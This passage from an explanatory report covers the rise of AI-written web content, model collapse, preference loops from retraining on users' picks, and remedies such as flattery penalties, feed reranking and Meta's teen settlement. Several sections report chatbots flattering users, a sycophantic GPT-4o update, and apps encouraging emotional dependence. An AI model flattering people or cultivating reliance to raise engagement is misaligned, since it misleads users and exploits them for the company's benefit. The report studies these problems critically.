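AI-written text can also reach new models directly. The newest and largest estimate comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for training. The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026) reports another estimate, by the firm Graphite.

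| Estimate | What it covers | Share written or edited by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages published since ChatGPT's release | Over a third |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language websites, mid-2025 | About 35% |
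| Graphite | New articles, early 2025 to early 2026 | About 50% |

Estimates of this kind depend heavily on method. The last three figures are higher than Pew's 10% partly because they leave out older pages. That doesn't explain why Visokay and colleagues found three times as much AI text on English pages as Pew did, even though both studies used the same archive and shared a detector. Much of that gap is probably because Visokay and colleagues corrected for AI text that detectors miss and left out very short pages.

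Visokay and colleagues found that the share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 a year in the two years before. It was 27.5% on the sites with the fewest important links to them and 11.6% on the most prominent, so a developer who favours prominent sites would collect less AI text.

No comparable estimate exists for images. Glickman and Sharot cite 15 billion AI-generated images online. *Dream machine* (2026) reports that Google had added its SynthID watermark to over 100 billion items by May 2026, but this total counts items produced by Google's tools, whether or not people posted them, and doesn't separate images from other items.

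### When retraining narrows a model

Training on AI output can make models worse with each generation, which researchers call model collapse. Rare things disappear first. Suppose one picture in a thousand shows an unusual kind of face, and a new model learns only from 1,000 pictures made by the old one. There is a 37% chance that none of them shows such a face (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If none does, the new model can't learn to draw one, and neither can any model trained only on its output.

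The effect of training on AI output depends heavily on how the developer uses it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train only on AI output, but that keeping enough real data in each round can prevent it. According to earlier work summarised in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), adding AI output to the old data can have very different effects from replacing the old data with it. Stability also depends on how good the first model was and how the amount of data grows.

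People usually post the AI pictures they like best, which adds a second kind of narrowing. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each request. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only the ones users picked to enlarge.

Suppose that a generator makes glamorous faces half of the time, and that users who see one glamorous and one plain face pick the glamorous one 60% of the time. If users choose from random pairs and the next generator learns only from their picks, its share of glamorous faces *p* becomes

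new *p* = *p* + 0.2*p*(1 − *p*)

This gives 55% after one round and 89% after ten. With many pictures to choose from instead of two, the share after ten rounds would be 98%, the same as in the earlier example of strong preference tuning (λ = 0.1). Ferbach and colleagues prove more generally that *t* rounds of picking and retraining have the same effect as preference tuning with a penalty weight of 1/*t*. A company could therefore amplify its users' tastes without training a reward model.

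*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports an experiment in which an image model retrained in this way produced more and more aeroplanes, the most preferred class of picture. Wei and colleagues assume that users' tastes drift towards whatever the model produces, as in the formal models of preference shift described earlier. They prove that if the model learns only from users' picks, anything with a large enough initial advantage comes to dominate both the model's output and the users' taste, even if it isn't what users would have liked best at the outset.

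### Can developers break the loop?

Developers can filter out AI text and keep human data in the training data. In the example with glamorous faces, suppose half of each new training set is the original pictures, half of which are glamorous. The share of glamorous pictures then settles at 55% instead of climbing towards 100%. Wei and colleagues prove that with enough real data, the model and its users always settle at the same point, wherever they began. However, their proof only applies when users' picks make up at most about a sixth of the data, or far less if users strongly favour some options over others. The example shows that a loop can be stable well outside that range, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

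Commercial practice gives some support to mixing synthetic and human text. Tramel (2026) notes that Microsoft trained some of its Phi language models largely on synthetic text and later returned to mixing in web data. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 language models and found that training on rephrased synthetic text alone was no faster than training on natural web text. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to keep human writing in their training data.

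Including human data from before the loop began limits how much a bias grows, but doesn't necessarily remove it. In the growth example, suppose half of each model's training data is this older data and the other half reflects people's current bias. With *a* = 1.3 and *s* = 0.2, the bias would level off at 1.86 times its original size. Even if the model learned only from the older data, it would still exaggerate the bias, and people's own bias would drift towards 1.3 times the original.

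A filter also can't catch biases that people have absorbed from AI. If someone has learned to think that bankers should look like the ones in Stable Diffusion pictures, her essay or photograph carries the bias, and a detector will correctly label it human. Dolezal and colleagues expect later stages of training to escape the problem because they mostly use newly generated data. But a chatbot tuned on its users' ratings wouldn't escape it, since users whose tastes have changed would pass the change on through their ratings.

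### Has anyone observed the whole loop?

No published experiment seems to have followed a preference about looks, status or comparison from people to a model, back to people and then into a new model. For looks, researchers have measured some of these steps. People rate pictures with attractive faces more highly, image generators produce unusually attractive faces, and in the hiring experiment by Alvero and colleagues, people who saw such faces judged real applicants more harshly. The researchers did not then retrain a model.

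Stable Diffusion's history comes closest to a full loop. People's ratings of early AI-generated pictures helped to train the filter that chose Stable Diffusion's training images. But the loop is complete only if looking at AI pictures had already changed those raters' tastes, and nobody knows whether it had. If it hadn't, the filter passed on their existing tastes.

For status and comparison, even the separate links are mostly unmeasured. Nobody has measured *a* by giving the same choices to a model and to the people whose writing trained it, or *s* by testing how much of a model's concern with rank passes to its users.

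People's taste in faces would be the easiest case to test. For a month, one group would see faces from an image generator every day and another would see ordinary photographs. Both groups would then pick their favourites from the same new set of generated pictures, and researchers would retrain a separate copy of the generator on each group's picks. Both copies would probably make more attractive faces than before, because people tend to pick attractive faces anyway. If the first group's copy made even more attractive faces than the second's, the change in that group's taste would have carried over into the retrained model.

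## Which changes to data, training and product design have been tried, and do they work?

A company could try to weaken comparison-based preferences by changing a model's training data, the reward the model learns from, the order of posts in a feed or the features of an app. The best evidence is for changing the order of posts, but the researchers who tested this were trying to reduce political hostility, not social comparison. As part of a settlement with US states, Meta is now changing several features related to social comparison, but nobody yet knows how well this will work.

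### Wider ratings and slower rewards

The program that filtered Stable Diffusion's training pictures learned largely from the ratings of photography fans and a small group of AI enthusiasts. Ratings from a wider public would help where tastes differ. Suppose half the public prefers a polished portrait to a plain one 80% of the time, and the other half 40% of the time. A developer who asks only the first half will overstate the demand for polish, since the public as a whole prefers it 60% of the time. But even with ratings from the whole public, strong tuning could make nearly every portrait polished, as in the earlier example with flattering answers.

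Collecting ratings from a wider range of people would do less to correct the bias towards attractive faces, because most people like them. A developer could instead ask raters whether a picture looks like a typical nurse or lawyer, or reward the generator for matching the range of faces in ordinary photographs. Users might then switch to a competitor whose generator makes more attractive faces. Nobody seems to have retrained a generator in either way and measured how attractive its faces were.

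For chatbots, Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the reward when the model agrees with the user, by just enough that tuning doesn't make agreement more common. In the earlier example, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the flattering answer's advantage, and the model would flatter exactly as often after tuning as before, however strong the tuning. The penalty wouldn't reduce flattery in a model that already flattered too much. It also requires software that recognises flattery, and crude software would penalise a chatbot for agreeing with users who are right.

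Developers could also reward later approval, for instance by asking users after a week whether the advice helped. This might solve only part of the problem. People in Kirk and colleagues' trial grew attached to a chatbot over several weeks, and someone who has become dependent on a chatbot may still rate it highly. Other countermeasures had limited success in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

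### What companies tell their models

Some developers also give their models written rules about engagement. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic tells its Claude models not to flatter people or try to increase engagement or reliance. It wants people to return to Claude only as they would to a trusted friend, because Claude adds something to their lives. It accepts reliance that users would endorse on reflection.

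OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, also forbids sycophancy. A section added in October 2025 tells models not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the model, and another rule bars them from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. Anthropic's standard is broader than OpenAI's rule on isolation but harder to check, because it depends on what a user would think after reflection. A tester can look for behaviour that encourages isolation, such as discouraging someone from seeing friends.

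OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy when the company released its flattering GPT-4o update, so a written rule alone is not enough. De Freitas and colleagues' goodbye test would be a simple way to check whether models follow the rules about engagement, but they ran it on companion apps, not on ChatGPT or Claude. Testers could also ask for feedback on essays and selfies, and count how often a model compares the user with other people unprompted. A ban on flattery alone would allow such comparisons whenever they are true.

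### Asking people what they want to see

In their Twitter audit, Milli and colleagues tested a feed based on stated preferences. They built it from the tweets each participant most wanted to see, out of the twenty or so that person had judged. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's own, but it risked reinforcing echo chambers because people tended to prefer tweets from their own political side.

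Ranking posts by what users say they want could have a similar side effect when the posts are about looks. A woman who says she wants fitness posts will get more of them, even if they make her unhappy with her body. Someone who enjoys comparing himself with others but won't admit it will get a feed that bores him. A platform that sends people 400 videos a day also can't ask about each one, so it has to predict most answers from a few, and the people who answer surveys may differ from other users.

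A platform could go further and limit how much its feed changes users' tastes, using the penalty or the influence budget described earlier, but those changes are hard to measure. Kanwal and Tran review research showing that people often form their preferences on the spot, so their answers depend on the wording and order of the questions and on whether they choose between options or rate them. A platform that surveyed its users to check for a shift in preferences might therefore cause one, or mistake the effect of a new question for a real shift.

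### Reranking feeds without the platform's help

Researchers no longer need a platform's permission to test a different ranking. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains how to do it with a browser extension that captures the posts the platform sends, rescores them and displays them in a new order.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used this method on X during the 2024 American election campaign, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version published in Science in 2025). A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic attitude, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. The 1,256 participants used X normally for three days. For the next seven, the extension moved flagged posts down the feed for one group and added flagged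 posts to the feed for another. Each group had its own control group. The table shows the effects on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Fewer flagged posts | More flagged posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger while using the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while using the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The emotional effects did not show up in the survey after the experiment, so they were probably brief. The change in warmth was small, considering that the first group saw 91% fewer flagged posts than its control group. Neither change to the feed significantly affected how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted. Piccardi and colleagues think a larger study might find a small effect on engagement.

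*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared five new ranking methods with the platforms' own in a longer and larger experiment, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. Two methods ranked posts higher if they expressed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of these also ranked insults and outrage lower. Another two replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged stereotypes of the parties and the other with posts likely to interest both sides. The last added news from reliable sources.

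Averaged over all five methods, political hostility fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100. People reported slightly worse experiences on social media, and their well-being didn't change. The claim of less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement" in the paper's subtitle fits X better than the other platforms, since active use rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X but fell by 0.37 on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit.

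These results may understate what a platform could achieve. The extension worked only in desktop browsers, so participants still saw the ordinary feed on their phones. Creators also had no reason to change their posts to suit a few thousand people. But Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes, and the fall in hostility only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The same method could test whether ranking affects social comparison. A language model would score each post for how strongly it invites upward comparison, and the extension would move high-scoring posts down for a random half of volunteers. Researchers would then measure how satisfied all the volunteers were with their looks and income, and the weight *b* the volunteers gave to relative position. The extension would miss teenagers who use Instagram only on their phones, the users critics worry about most.

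### What users can do themselves

People who dislike how a feed is changing them can ignore its suggestions. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model this choice. A person's view on some subject is a number between −1 and 1. If she clicks on a recommendation *u*, then

next view = α × (original view) + β × (friends' average view) + (1 − α − β) × *u*

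If she ignores it, only the first two terms count, scaled up so their weights add to one. Suppose she and her friends start with no interest in luxury goods (0), the feed constantly promotes them (1), α = 0.4 and β = 0.2. If everyone always clicks, they all end up at 0.5. If she alone ignores every recommendation, she ends up at about 0.17, because her friends still pass on some of the feed's influence.

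In the model, the user cuts her chance of clicking whenever her view moves too far from where it began. If the feed and her friends stay far enough from her original view, that chance eventually falls to zero. This protects her view, but she loses whatever she enjoyed in the feed, so it is worthwhile only if she cares enough about staying as she was. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh tested this with proofs and simulations, not real users. Real people may not notice that they are changing. Ignoring a post may also work less well against social comparison, since a glimpse of a better-looking person can be enough to trigger it.

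Users can also act together. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 people, 32 of whom had deliberately interacted with posts, or avoided doing so, to influence what others saw. Such campaigns can work because many recommender systems infer one person's tastes from other people's. With limited data, these systems may learn only the strongest patterns.

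For example, suppose 90 people each give a rating of 1 to the same ten popular books, and ten other people do the same for ten niche books. The strength of each pattern in the table of ratings (its singular value) is the square root of the number of people times the number of books, which is 30 for the popular books and 10 for the niche ones. Software that can't learn patterns weaker than 15 will recommend popular books to everyone. It can learn the niche pattern if enough mainstream readers also rate a niche book highly, but if they do this too much, it will wrongly classify them as niche readers.

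Fedorova and colleagues tried this on data from Goodreads, a site where people list and rate books. They trained a small language model to recommend books, then simulated a campaign by adding niche titles to many mainstream readers' records and retraining the model. Niche readers got much better recommendations, and overall accuracy barely changed. But the simulated campaign involved 80% of mainstream readers, far more than could be expected to join a real one.

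People who want to see more ordinary bodies could try the same tactic, but so could people who sell diet plans. A platform that earns money from engagement has little reason to stop either group, because people who join a campaign interact more.

### What Meta agreed to change

The most extensive product changes come from Meta's settlement with the states. PPC Land (2026) reports that a federal judge in Oakland entered the consent judgment, a settlement with the force of a court order, on 26 August 2026. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. It will pay up to about $17.2 billion, of which about $5 billion depends on its rivals accepting similar obligations. *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026), a report from the American think tank AEI, gives a figure of about $18 billion, which includes a separate agreement with Texas.

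| Feature | What the judgment requires for users aged 13 to 17 |
|---|---|
| Likes | Numbers of likes and reactions hidden by default |
| Filters | No filters that reshape a face in ways that would otherwise take surgery or extreme make-up |
| Feed | An option to see only accounts the user follows, in chronological order |
| Time | By default, two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook, and no access from midnight to 6 a.m. |
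| Breaks | A notice after 15 minutes of continuous use, and pauses at 60 and 90 minutes a day |

Meta must hide like counts from teenagers on other people's posts as well as their own, though a supervising parent can turn the counts back on. Meta (2026) describes the rule this way, as does PPC Land's report on the judgment, and the California Attorney General's Office's summary has no exception for other people's posts. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026) and a commentary from AEI mention only the counts on teenagers' own posts. Covering both matters because a girl who couldn't see her own count but knew that a classmate's selfie had 300 likes could still compare herself with others.

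There is little evidence that hiding likes helps. Meta tested it in an experiment called Project Daisy. Platformer reports that earlier research had linked getting fewer likes with worse mental health in some teenagers, particularly girls. Wells and colleagues quoted an internal slide from 2020 saying that the experiment had not changed overall measures of well-being, and Meta has long called the results inconclusive. The states alleged that Meta expected hiding likes to cost it 1% of its advertising revenue and then decided against making hidden likes the default. That forecast would give Meta a motive for its decision, but it isn't evidence that hiding likes works. Based on advertising revenue in the second quarter of 2026, 1% would be about $600 million for the quarter, though hiding the counts only from teenagers would presumably cost much less.

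In *The effect of Instagram 'likes' on women's social comparison and body dissatisfaction*, Tiggemann and colleagues (2018) showed 220 female students pictures of thin or average-sized women with many or few likes. The pictures of thin women made participants less satisfied with their bodies and faces. A high number of likes made participants less satisfied with their faces, but did not affect their body satisfaction or how much they compared themselves with the women. So the pictures seem to matter more than the number of likes. The experiment did not test what happens when people can't see the likes on their own posts.

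The rule on filters adds only a ban on extreme make-up filters, since Meta already blocked teenagers from using filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Teenagers can still smooth their skin and add ordinary make-up. The rule also covers only filters they apply to their own content, so they can still see adults' filtered faces and AI-generated ones.

According to *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026), the chronological feed arrives in December 2026, and teenagers who choose it can still open the algorithmic one. Few may choose it, since Platformer notes that hardly anyone adopted Meta's earlier prompts to take a break, which Meta is now turning on by default. Meta must offer the feed to each new teenage user and repeat the offer every 90 days, unless the teenager turns off the reminders, and it may not preselect an answer. In the 2023 experiment by Guess and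 others, people with a chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. Less use could benefit teenagers, but it gives Meta a reason not to make the option attractive.

The time limit may mostly move teenagers to other apps. Meta says that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another", and Allcott and colleagues found that adults who left Instagram did the same. If Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept equivalent rules, Meta's daily limit will fall to one hour per app.

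An independent auditor will review Meta's compliance with the settlement every year for five years, but its recommendations are non-binding. According to Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, the states will apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Other critics Bansal and Hendrix interviewed objected that the settlement does not change infinite scroll or the default algorithms and relies too much on parents. The Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group, welcomed the changes but wants rules that judge companies by how their systems affect children.

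No data on the effects exist yet, because the first changes are only now reaching users. Meta will share data from consenting users with a new research foundation, which could help. But several changes are arriving within a few months of each other, so if teenagers become happier, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible. Researchers could compare 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds, who are exempt. In the first year, the judgment allows Meta's age checks to mistake 10% to 14% of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults, depending on the method. Errors at that rate would make a true effect of 0.10 standard deviations appear to be about 0.09, which is tolerable. A larger problem is that many people leave school and home at 18, which could also affect how happy they are.

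### Who decides which preferences to discourage?

All of these measures require someone to decide which preferences are worth discouraging. The same fitness feed may make one person miserable and motivate another, and the Instagram executive who called competition the fun part may have been right about many users. A company that shows those users less competitive content without telling them is overriding their choices for their own good, and may be wrong about what is good for them.

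Kanwal and Tran argue that systems which structure people's interactions "are never neutral", because every design makes some actions easier and others harder. Even chronological order favours people who post often. If a user follows two friends, one who posts nine times a day and one who posts once, the first will fill 90% of her feed. Showing posts at random would have the same bias.

Some kinds of influence are still less acceptable than others. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, the same tool could make people warmer or colder towards their opponents, and about three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. A company that can reduce envy without its users noticing could also increase it. Kanwal and Tran accept that institutions sometimes shape preferences deliberately, as when schools teach fairness or health campaigns discourage smoking. But they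 want people to endorse the results on reflection, and they want safeguards against manipulation. Schools and health campaigns also work in the open, so people can argue with them.

Some limits on comparison can be justified without knowing what is good for other people. Competition for likes may resemble Frank's arms race, which everyone would be better off agreeing to stop. If a teenager hides like counts only on her own screen, her classmates can still see them and choose their photographs accordingly. If most of the class would prefer to do without the counts, a shared rule gives them what they can't get alone. This argument fails if most of them enjoy the contest, so it depends on what they say when asked in private.

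For minors, the settlement leaves much of the decision to parents, who can restore like counts or require the chronological feed. This allows for families with different values, but a parent who cares intensely about looks or popularity may misjudge how much comparison is healthy. For adults, a platform could explain what a new ranking is meant to do, let people try it for a month, and then ask them to choose between it and the old one. It should not preselect either option, since many people keep the default. Users who have tried both feeds know more about what they are choosing, although the month may also have changed what they like.
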